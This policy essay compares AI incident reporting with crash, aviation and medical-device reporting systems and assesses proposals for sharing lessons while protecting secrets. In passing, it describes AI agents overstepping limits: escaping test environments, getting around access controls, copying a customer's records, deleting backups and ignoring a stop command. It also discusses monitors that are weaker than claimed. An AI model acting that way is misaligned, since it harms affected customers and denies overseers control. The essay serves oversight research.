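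The file's biggest gap for researchers is mileage, which NHTSA doesn't collect, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the file alone. Waymo voluntarily fills this gap and releases data on where its cars drive so that others can repeat its safety comparisons. Waymo (2025) also publishes the dates and locations of its crashes, matched to NHTSA's report numbers. Since Waymo publishes crash details that NHTSA removes for privacy, its competitors would struggle to argue that no company could safely release more.

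Companies can also learn from one another's published failures, so a system that lets some companies hide theirs gives those companies a small advantage. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles after some had driven into gates and chains. That September a Tesla robotaxi hit a metal chain at the entrance to a parking lot. Tesla's engineers could have read about Waymo's problem before that crash, but Waymo's engineers couldn't read about Tesla's until May 2026.

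A published narrative can still be inaccurate, because the company writes it. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a criminal case. Investigators could establish the omission because the car had recorded video, so a duty to report works much better when the company must also keep the evidence.

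### Where the comparison with frontier models fails

A crash report rarely helps anyone cause another crash. There are exceptions, such as the discovery by protesters in San Francisco in 2023 that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a robotaxi, but a report that a car reversed into a pole is of little use to an attacker. By contrast, if an AI agent escapes from its test environment, the account of how it did so may be the most dangerous part of the report until someone fixes the flaw. A regulator of frontier models would therefore have a much better reason than NHTSA to let companies withhold parts of the narrative, at least temporarily.

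NHTSA's reason for publishing the other fields is also weaker for AI. Crashes happen on public roads, where police and witnesses see them, so the file mostly collects facts available elsewhere. An AI agent can break out of a test without anyone seeing it, and the developer may hold the only record. Publication is therefore more sensitive for the company, but also more valuable to the public, since there is no police report to match against a redacted entry.

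Another difference is that a carmaker's report is one of thousands, whereas a frontier developer's might be the only one that month and attract headlines around the world. So the developer would have a stronger motive to write as little as possible, and readers would have fewer cases to compare. From the first day, a regulator could still make public whether a model was in testing, what harm it did and how long the developer took to notice, because those fields would rarely reveal a flaw or a training method.

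## Aviation and medical devices: what confidential reporting gained and hid

NHTSA names companies in its crash file but lets them withhold their accounts of what happened, whereas the main US system for voluntary aviation reports publishes pilots' accounts and removes the names. Aviation is the usual example for the claim that confidentiality brings more reports and therefore more safety. Medical devices complicate that claim, because for about two decades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some makers report malfunctions and injuries outside its public database, and surgeons could not see how often the devices failed.

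### How NASA handles a pilot's report

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too low while approaching Washington's Dulles airport but survived. The pilots told their company, but there was no system for sharing the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021). Six weeks later TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on the same approach, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that pilots would be less likely to trust the programme because the FAA also punishes them for breaking its rules. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

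NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker files it online or by post. A strip at the top carries the person's name and address.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. They combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to study in detail.
3. If the report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that is able to fix it.
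4. For the reports chosen for detailed study, an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something, and then codes the event by type.
5. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and deletes its own record of the name and address.
6. After a final check, NASA adds the account to a public database and destroys the original.

NASA removes company names as well. The FAA may not ask who filed a report, and NASA may not tell it.

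The reporter also gets some relief, which NASA calls immunity, if the FAA learns of a violation in another way. The FAA can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the person in violation during the previous five years, and the person must prove that they filed within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

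ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 8,800 a month, and by April 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA.

Some of these reports changed practice. From 2014 to 2023 NASA issued 1,556 alerts, roughly one for every 600 reports. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. Another alert revealed that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart gave different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA promised to correct the error. Such fixes are useful and inexpensive. But NASA chose the examples, and its briefing doesn't say how many alerts led to a change.

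The public does not see every report. According to an old article by the news site InvestigateWest, NASA fully processed and published 20% of them when the programme's funding had not risen for years. NASA also does not verify the accounts it publishes, as its *ASRS Database Online* warns. Once NASA has destroyed the original report, nobody can ask the person who filed it any questions.

### Warnings that nobody used

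In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that safety data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* says the FAA neither analysed the data properly nor acted in time. FlightGlobal reports that the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time".

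ASRS is one of at least six US systems that collect such reports, and NTSB (2026) noted that estimates of the number of close encounters conflicted. When the accident investigators asked for more detailed data, the FAA's air traffic arm declined to provide it, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. Protecting reporters had evidently not stopped people from supplying the information, and the failure came later, inside the agency that received it.

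### Europe's compulsory version

ASRS relies on voluntary reports, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, controllers, engineers and other aviation workers to report events that may pose a significant risk, normally within 72 hours. Their employer then has 72 hours to tell the regulator. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, the employer must send the regulator any preliminary results within 30 days and should normally send final results within three months.

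The regulation also protects people who file reports and anyone mentioned in them. Employers may not punish them for what a report reveals. Governments must not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they learn of only through a report, although national criminal law can override this. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and victims can still sue.

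A ban on punishment protects a pilot even when everyone knows who filed the report. Removing the pilot's name from a database would do little to protect them from the airline, which can usually tell which crew was flying.

The EU keeps far more from the public than NASA does. Aviation regulators and accident investigators can search every report in a central database. Manufacturers, airlines and researchers can ask for information, but they generally get only what they need for a stated purpose and may not pass it on without permission. For everyone else, each country must publish a yearly review with totals, trends and the action it has taken. It may also choose to publish individual reports without names. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the press has no right to the reports under this law.

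Switzerland, which applies EU aviation rules, handled 14,972 reports in 2025. Its regulator, FOCA, attributes the growth in reports since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture.

### The reports that surgeons could not see

US law requires medical device makers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The agency now receives more than two million reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*, and publishes them in a database called MAUDE. It discloses the manufacturer's name but removes trade secrets and the identities of the hospital and the person who reported.

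From 1997, some device makers could send the FDA periodic spreadsheets instead of individual reports on problems the agency considered well known. Larry Kessler, a former official who proposed the arrangement, said it followed scandals over under-reporting. After Congress allowed criminal penalties, thousands of reports arrived each month, and about 15 people had to review them. Many were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". The programme was a sensible way to save work. The FDA says it did not publish the spreadsheets because their format did not fit MAUDE.

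In 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the FDA's hidden database since 2016. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions.

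After a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the public database and found nothing. More than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Even Robert Califf, who had led the FDA, had never heard of the programme. An FDA official had mentioned it in a surgical journal in 2004, but few doctors would have known to look there.

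The programme could also mislead doctors who were choosing between products. Medtronic used exemptions for its staplers until July 2017, whereas Ethicon, the other large maker, says it did not. A consultant to device companies told KFF Health News that sales representatives could show doctors only the public reports. A company without an exemption could therefore look worse because its reports were visible.

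### What the FDA released

The FDA ended the programme in June 2019. In *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Jeff Shuren, head of its device centre, announced that the agency had revoked the exemptions of the last 13 makers, out of 108 exemptions granted, and had posted the old data. The files hold more than six million records, some updating earlier ones. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million separate incidents, more than 66,000 of them involving staplers.

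The files also included 176 deaths, although the programme's rules excluded deaths except for some involving certain heart valves. That exception covered about two-thirds of the deaths, and only eight of the other 59 appeared to have a correction in a later summary. The FDA said it normally contacted the maker in such cases and sometimes required a public report, but outsiders could not check whether it had done so until the files were released.

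Releasing the files could not restore all the lost information, because the summaries give codes for what went wrong with a device but have no field for a written account of the event. The FDA did not add the codes for patients' injuries until 2022.

The FDA tightened its regulation of surgical staplers in October 2021, after roughly 20 years of receiving reports about them that were hidden from the public. A news story seems to have prompted the change, since the agency began its review soon after it ran. KFF Health News later reported that the publicity also helped a patient decide to sue a stapler maker.

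The FDA still lets manufacturers summarize malfunction reports for more than 5,600 types of device. But the summaries appear in the public database, and manufacturers may not use them for deaths or serious injuries. A single entry can represent 156 events, so a reader who counts entries may undercount events. Even so, this is a much better way to save reviewers' time.

### The systems compared

| | NASA's ASRS | EU aviation regulation | FDA summaries, 1997–2019 |
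|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | The reporter, others involved and their companies | Reporters and people named in reports; companies too, if a country publishes anonymised reports | In practice, the manufacturer |
| What is hidden | Names and identifying details | Personal details, and usually the individual reports | The individual events |
| For how long | Permanently | No time limit | Up to 20 years, until the 2019 release |
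| Who outside can check | Anyone can read the published accounts, but nobody can trace them to their source | Airlines, manufacturers and researchers, on request; the public sees totals | Almost nobody before 2019; a records request could take two years |

ASRS publishes much of what happened but withholds the reporter's identity. The FDA's programme kept the events themselves from the public. Until 2017, when the agency began requiring manufacturers to publish a quarterly total, the public could not even tell that a report existed.

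### How strong the evidence is

Neither system was a controlled trial, and ASRS is weaker evidence for confidentiality than its reputation suggests. It combines confidentiality with relief from penalties, so we cannot tell from its totals which of the two persuades people to report. The relief gives pilots a particularly good reason to file when they think the FAA may have noticed a mistake. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the drop is not evidence of a change in trust.

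The evidence from air traffic controllers is somewhat better. Rosenkrans (2012) writes in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* that controllers filed far more reports after a programme designed for them began, and that ASRS officials found these reports more candid. But this only compares reporting before and after the programme began, and attitudes among controllers and their managers may have changed for other reasons. It is even harder to link reporting to fewer crashes, because aircraft, radar and training have also improved as flying has become much safer since 1976.

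The FDA's programme cannot show whether secrecy brings in more reports, because companies already had a legal duty to report. If anything, Kessler's account suggests that the threat of prosecution worked. The programme does show that secrecy can badly distort a public record. Medtronic's public reports about staples (not staplers) rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended, and it is very unlikely that staples had become 11 times more dangerous.

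Open reports would probably have prevented some injuries, though the data cannot prove it. The FDA does not know how often doctors use each device, so a surgeon who saw 10,000 stapler reports could not have calculated the risk in one operation. The surgeon could still have prepared for a misfire or asked the maker about it. On balance, the two cases support hiding the names of people who report, but give very little support to hiding the events they report.

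### Five companies and three incidents

*Message Incoming*, a 2024 proposal by Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, would create an AI reporting hub modelled partly on ASRS. Because NIST does not enforce rules, it would take NASA's role. The comparison with aviation works fairly well for individual engineers, who make honest mistakes as pilots do. The OpenAI staff who advised in June 2026 that a test did not need to stop are the kind of people ASRS protects.

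Anonymizing incident reports works badly for AI companies. An aviation report about a confusing runway could come from any of thousands of flight crews, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a reader may be able to guess which one filed a report.

Suppose there are five companies: Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm. Everyone knows that only Dogwood makes models for robots, only Alder and Birch test their agents' hacking skills, and all except Dogwood sell coding agents. In one year the companies report three incidents, and the regulator publishes a sentence about each without naming anyone.

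| Published notice | Who it could be, to the public | Who it could be, to Alder |
|---|---|---|
| A warehouse robot ignored a command to stop | Dogwood | Dogwood |
| An agent escaped during a hacking test | Alder or Birch | Birch |
| A coding agent deleted a customer's backups | Alder, Birch, Cedar or Elm | Alder itself |

If the notices gave no details, each of the three incidents could belong to any of the five companies, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible combinations. The details reduce these to 1 × 2 × 4 = 8. Alder knows that the third incident was its own and the second was not, which leaves one combination and identifies both of the rivals that reported. A journalist could learn nearly as much by phoning Alder and Birch about the escape. Alder could truthfully deny it, and a "no comment" from Birch would then effectively confirm that the incident was Birch's.

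Publishing only totals does not solve this, because a table that lists one robot incident still points to Dogwood. The regulator could merge the categories and announce "three incidents". That would protect everyone, but engineers would learn nothing from it. California will face the same choice with its anonymised annual report if the report covers only a few events.

Making reports more useful also makes it easier to identify the developer. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports of attacks on agents to include details such as tools, permissions and software versions, which together could identify a developer almost as surely as its name would.

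A regulator should therefore be wary of promising anonymity to frontier developers, because it probably cannot keep the promise. MAUDE's ordinary reports are a more realistic model, since they name the company but remove trade secrets and the identity of whoever reported. Engineers would need more protection than that, because if only three people were on duty when an agent escaped, their employer could easily guess which of them had written the report. Europe's ban on punishing people who report incidents would protect them better than removing their names.

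## Proposals for spreading lessons without exposing secrets

Removing a developer's name from an incident report does little to hide its identity when only a handful of companies train frontier models. Most proposals would therefore restrict who can read the details. Some would give them to a group of developers, others to independent investigators or a federal agency. METR has tried another approach with Anthropic, in which an outsider reads the unredacted evidence and tells the public how much it matters.

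### A circle of developers

In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The Forum's issue brief of May 2026 names six companies in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as a jailbreak or a way of corrupting training data;
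- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons, offensive hacking and "model autonomy".

A company may use the information it receives only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards or testing models. This protects trade secrets more than confidentiality alone, because a rival that learns about a failure may not use that knowledge to build a better product. But the limit is hard to enforce, because an engineer who has learned how a competitor trains its models can't forget it when she goes back to work on her own company's models. The brief also describes no penalty for misuse.

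Because the agreement is voluntary, the developer that had the incident decides whether to tell the others. The small number of readers reduces the risk that an attacker or a foreign intelligence service will see a dangerous detail. The public benefits only if the six companies act on what they learn.

The agreement covers attacks on models more clearly than attacks by models. In the invented freight incident, the agent exploited a flaw in a program that fetches software packages, not in the model. The developer could still describe the agent's conduct as a problem of "model autonomy", but a cautious lawyer might decide the agreement didn't cover it.

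The Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and says that exchanges have led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found that details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The 2026 brief explains the permitted uses but still doesn't give the number of exchanges.

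The events of July 2026 are not encouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the pilot, and OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May, yet Anthropic searched its own test logs only after OpenAI went public. OpenAI may have told other members something earlier in private, but the best-documented case of one frontier developer learning from another's failure happened through public disclosure.

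A club of developers also leaves out many people who need its warnings. Neither Hugging Face nor JFrog is one of the six members. A small company that runs agents in the same kind of test environment faces the same danger as OpenAI, but would learn of a flaw months after its larger competitors. Customers and the public would hear about it only if a member chose to tell them.

The Forum plans to admit other frontier developers and explore exchanges with governments, which would help some outsiders. Starting small is reasonable, because companies will say less in front of sixty firms than in front of five. Members could keep the detailed exchange private and still publish a short warning for everyone else once a fix was ready, though the agreement, as the brief describes it, doesn't require them to.

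In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose wider sharing through "dedicated, trusted systems" that would pass threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons between AI companies, the rest of industry and government. They interviewed more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society and had experts rank possible projects. These systems came second for importance but only sixth for cost-effectiveness. The participants evidently expected them to be harder to build than an open library of security guidance, which came first for cost-effectiveness.

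These rankings are informed opinions, not evidence that a sharing centre would work. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations. Its detailed disclosure doesn't link information sharing to their businesses, so this recommendation is probably less affected by those interests.

### Near misses: private exchange or legal duty

The Forum's brief distinguishes information sharing and incident reporting from incident response, the urgent work of containing and recovering from damage. A government can create a reporting portal without having anyone able to respond to the reports, and the Forum reasonably asks governments to develop reporting and response together.

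The Forum also uses the distinction between sharing and reporting to make a more contentious recommendation, that near misses should generally be handled through voluntary exchange rather than compulsory reporting. It argues that broad definitions would produce too many reports for officials to find the serious ones, and that companies would interpret vague definitions differently. It also warns that companies would tell other developers less about a problem if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report it.

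GovAI, by contrast, recommends a legal duty to report near misses and incidents that occur during training, testing and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a framework published in 2025, similarly defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. It lists several uses for the reports, including discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. Near misses help both insurers and engineers, but an insurer mainly needs counts and losses, while an engineer testing a safeguard needs to know what got past it.

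The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow, but their concern about volume is real. The FDA received so many device reports that it began accepting spreadsheets instead, and many researchers suspect that AI agents have escaped from tests hundreds or thousands of times. A regulator could still accept a few lines about each near miss, perhaps in a monthly batch, and ask for a full account only when one looked important. That would keep the duty manageable without letting companies alone decide which warnings reach the government.

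The Forum also objects to short deadlines that only work if a company has already found the cause. The EU's code of practice largely solves this problem by letting companies report the basic facts first and the root-cause analysis later.

When the reporting duty begins matters as much as the deadline. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends treating frontier AI development as a "security-critical" sector, like civilian nuclear power and aviation, and requiring incident reports after deployment. A regime limited to deployed models could miss an unreleased model that escapes from a test, as in the Hugging Face breach.

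### Independent investigations and evidence in court

An investigator could read everything a developer holds and publish only what others need. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, because voluntary investigations so far have left important questions unanswered. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research extensive access after the Hugging Face breach, but it chose the period they studied, which began a month after the first warning signs.

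Three of GovAI's other recommendations would make such an investigation more useful. Developers would have to preserve specified data. They would also have to make it easier to trace an agent to the company running it, since Hugging Face couldn't trace the agent when it first announced the attack. After an investigation, the developer would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that it had made them. This last step addresses the kind of failure that occurred before the 2025 collision near Washington, when the FAA did too little with the warnings it had.

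A dedicated investigator has been proposed before. In 2024 CSET, the Georgetown research group, called for an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that members of Congress from both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI matters in November 2026.

An earlier Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and outside experts, published a severe report in 2024 on how hackers linked to China had entered Microsoft's email service. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. But the board had no power to demand documents, and the administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

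The NTSB has stronger legal authority, because federal law lets it publish information related to a trade secret to protect health and safety, normally after the company has had a chance to comment. An AI incident investigator with the same power could explain that a training method had taught agents to get around access controls, even if the developer considered the method secret. The investigator might misjudge how much detail the explanation needed, but the decision would not be left to the company that had the accident.

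An investigation would produce a better account of developers' mistakes, which would add to their fear of lawsuits. The Forum warns in its brief that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies expect penalties or legal liability. To address this, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes a safe harbour from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours.

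The details of a safe harbour determine who bears the losses from an accident. If regulators promise not to fine companies that report, as a White House task force reportedly advised in November, a victim can still sue. If the law cancels the developer's liability for the accident, the freight company can't recover its losses from the developer. A rule that keeps the report out of court, like the one in CIRCIA, is a reasonable middle course. Similarly, nobody can use the NTSB's accident reports in a civil suit for damages, although its investigators' factual findings are generally usable.

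Such a rule is fair to victims only if the underlying evidence survives. The freight company could do without the developer's report if it could obtain the agent's logs, but not if the developer had deleted them. GovAI's recommendation on preserving data is therefore important to its safe harbour. IAPS also proposes legal sanctions for companies that misreport deliberately or through negligence, so that a company can't gain protection with a misleading account.

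### A confidential federal hub

In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Croxton and colleagues for a voluntary federal reporting hub, probably at NIST. Companies, researchers and the public could report to it. The form would allow a full account but require very little information, and only government agencies could see sensitive system specifications. Croxton and colleagues estimated the cost at $10–25 million a year.

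The hub would reward companies for contributing, for example by giving them other companies' information sooner or in more detail. A company could stop the hub from sharing its report, but would lose that access unless it let the hub share a redacted, anonymous version. This would restore an incentive that Congress removed in the 2015 act on sharing cyber threat information.

There are so few companies that readers may be able to tell which one a redacted report came from. The hub's staff could also pass reports to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court. The proposal asks for steps to minimise retribution against companies that volunteer information, but it doesn't specify any. A company's lawyers would want much stronger protection before advising it to report.

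Several bills in Congress would create a federal channel or give outsiders access to developers' confidential material. The table shows the status of four of them in early December 2026.

| Bill | Status | Who would see confidential material |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Introduced on 21 July | NIST |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Introduced in July; Trahan has since revised it | Commerce Department, state attorneys general and auditors, under the July text |
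| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | New bill | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies |

In June Representative Nathaniel Moran also proposed the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would require some developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. None of these proposals is law, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its session ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

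#### Warner's public database

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* is the closest of these bills to the federation's hub. The American Institute of Physics listed no co-sponsors for it in August. NIST would have to set up a voluntary reporting channel and a public database of AI incidents within a year. Its director would decide which incidents to include. Before publishing information about a safety incident, the director would have to consult the developer, who could object but couldn't veto publication.

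Information sent through the channel "shall be exempt from disclosure and withheld" under federal and state records laws, so a report would keep its protection when one government passes it to another. Sharing the information would also not count as "a waiver of any applicable privilege or protection, including trade secret protection". These clauses deal well with trade secrets, but the exemption never expires, even for flaws that everyone has repaired.

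One clause of the bill requires NIST to withhold whatever it receives, while another requires it to use the same information to fill the public database. A court would probably reconcile them by treating an anonymised entry as separate from the report behind it, but the bill should make that distinction explicit.

Each entry must also anonymise "those affected" unless they consent to being named. That term clearly covers the freight company, but less clearly the developer whose agent broke in. If the developer is covered, the database could contain entries that describe an accident in detail without identifying the product that caused it.

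The duty to consult applies to safety incidents but not to security incidents, even though details of security incidents are more likely to help an attacker. The freight break-in might not clearly fit either definition. A safety incident must materially increase the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment, and customer records may not count as property. NIST would have to publish non-binding examples to explain the test.

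The incident section protects a company from readers of public records but doesn't limit how regulators or courts may use its report, so it does little for a company that mainly fears being sued. Because reporting would be voluntary, that omission could leave the database with few entries from developers.

Warner's bill would also have agencies check within 90 days whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process works for weaknesses in AI systems. Under that process, agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence or other purposes. The bill doesn't settle whether a weakness that a developer reported to NIST could enter the process. A developer might hesitate to report a flaw if an intelligence agency could argue for leaving it unfixed.

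#### The July text of the FRONTIER Act

The original *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The bill uses California's four categories but, unlike California, would count a stolen model or a loss of control even if no one was hurt. If the freight developer had lost control of its agent, it would probably have to report. In September LegiScan listed this version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

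Officials would have to restrict incident reports to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information". But state attorneys general could opt in to receive them, and could then sue the developer for up to $1 million per day of violation. The reporting section doesn't itself exempt the reports from FOIA or state records laws.

Like California's SB 53, the bill lets developers redact the documents they must publish. The permitted grounds are nearly the same, but the bill adds "risk-prevention mechanisms", so a company could withhold how a monitor works even if that wasn't a trade secret. The government's annual report on incidents must be anonymous and aggregated, and it must also leave out anything that would compromise such a mechanism. Other developers would particularly want to know which safeguard had failed, and this clause gives officials a reason not to tell them. A better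 clause would protect the mechanism only until the developer had replaced it.

The bill also improves on SB 53 by requiring developers to send the Commerce Department the full version whenever they redact a published document, so an official could check whether the redaction was justified. The section on audits makes this requirement less clear, because it gives the department only a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

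#### MONITOR and SAFE AI

The two newest proposals would have outsiders examine frontier models before anything goes wrong. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release and rely on independent organisations to verify its safety. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, according to the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), before publishing the discussion draft.

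An evaluator who had already tested a model would understand a report about it much faster than an official starting with a four-line summary. But evaluators would also learn a lot that was unrelated to any incident. The Trade Secrets Act would deter federal employees from leaking this information, but it doesn't generally cover the staff of a private verification body. A law relying on such bodies would therefore need its own penalties or strict contracts.

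The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could discourage candid reports, since admitting that an agent caused the damage might prove most of the case against the developer. But if liability didn't depend on fault, an analysis showing that the engineers had been careless would hurt the developer less, because it would already owe compensation.

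Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and that none of the three frontier bills they compare would override stronger state laws. California's reports and the limits on sharing them would therefore stay in place unless the state changed them.

### An outsider who reads the unredacted evidence

Some evidence will stay secret under any of these designs. METR's work with Anthropic in October and November 2026 shows what an independent reader can still tell the public about that evidence. That work concerned risk reports, in which a developer assesses the dangers of its own models, rather than incident reports, but readers had the same difficulty judging a conclusion without seeing all the evidence behind it.

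Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

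After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only that version could not have found this out. METR could tell the public its conclusion without publishing the examples.

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, this time after seeing internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

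Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers progress faster. If rapid progress is dangerous, sharing that evidence puts the public at risk. But the same evidence is commercially valuable, so outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy protects the public and how much protects Anthropic.

The same reason would apply to only part of an incident report. It could justify withholding how the freight developer trained its agent, if the method was new and effective. It is a poor reason to hide how the monitor failed, because that information would mainly help competitors make their own agents safer.

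On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that an outside assessment may have put some pressure on the company, but doesn't prove that METR changed the decision.

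How well this arrangement protects all four interests depends largely on the reviewer's own security. But readers have to take the reviewer's word for its findings. The developer can also choose a sympathetic reviewer or restrict what the reviewer sees, and a reviewer that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's conclusions were unflattering, which is some evidence that it resisted that pressure.

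The July FRONTIER Act would turn part of this practice into law. Large developers would have to show auditors the unredacted versions of their published documents, though they could require auditors to read them in person and ban note-taking or copying. The largest developers would also need to use a licensed verification organisation, whose report would have to describe any material limit on what it could see. This modest requirement would stop a company from presenting a narrow review as a thorough one.

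The White House may bring in external audits sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. How much the public learns will depend largely on whether those auditors may publish their conclusions. Auditors should at least be free to say whether they accept the company's reason for each redaction and whether the redacted text changes their verdict.

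### The freight report under each design

The table applies the four designs to the eight fields of the invented freight report. It assumes that the developer reports promptly in March and, as before, that users have installed the repair by June. The investigation column assumes an investigator with powers like the NTSB's, and the hub column follows Warner's bill.

| Field | Developers' circle | Independent investigation | Federal hub | Outside reader |
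|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Members | Public | Public | Public, if the developer agrees |
| Model | Members, if the developer names it | Investigator; public once the developer announces it | NIST; perhaps the public | Reader; public learns it was in testing |
| Harm | Members | Public | Public | Public |
| Victim | Probably nobody | Investigator; public learns the industry | NIST; public only with the victim's consent | Reader |
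| Flaw used | Members, in March | The program's maker in March; public after June | NIST; public when the director decides | Reader, who can tell the public how serious it was |
| Safeguard that failed | Members | All developers, once replaced | NIST; public if it lists the failure as a cause | Reader, who can tell the public whether it was weaker than claimed |
| Training details | Probably nobody | Investigator; public learns the general cause | NIST, if the developer includes them | Reader, who can tell the public whether they matter |
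| Repair | Members | Everyone who runs the program | NIST; public if it includes the repair | Reader, who can check that it works |

The circle could warn other large developers within days, before anyone had repaired the flaw. An investigation would take much longer, as a full NTSB inquiry often takes a year or more. By the time the investigator published its findings, nearly everyone would have installed the repair and the developer would probably have replaced its monitor, so most of the cybersecurity reasons for redaction would be gone. A private warning followed by a public report would therefore protect more people than either alone.

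The training details are different because they might remain valuable for years. If the developer blamed an unlucky software flaw but the training records showed that the agent had learned to get around barriers, the outside reader, unlike the circle and the hub, could tell the public that the official explanation was incomplete.

The freight company could still be the last to learn that the developer's agent copied its records. The Forum's agreement is for developers, Warner's database protects a victim's name but doesn't require anyone to contact the victim, and an outside reader works under the developer's confidentiality terms. An investigator would probably call the company, if only to ask for its logs. A law based on any of these designs should require the developer to notify the affected company as soon as it knows whose records its agent has copied.
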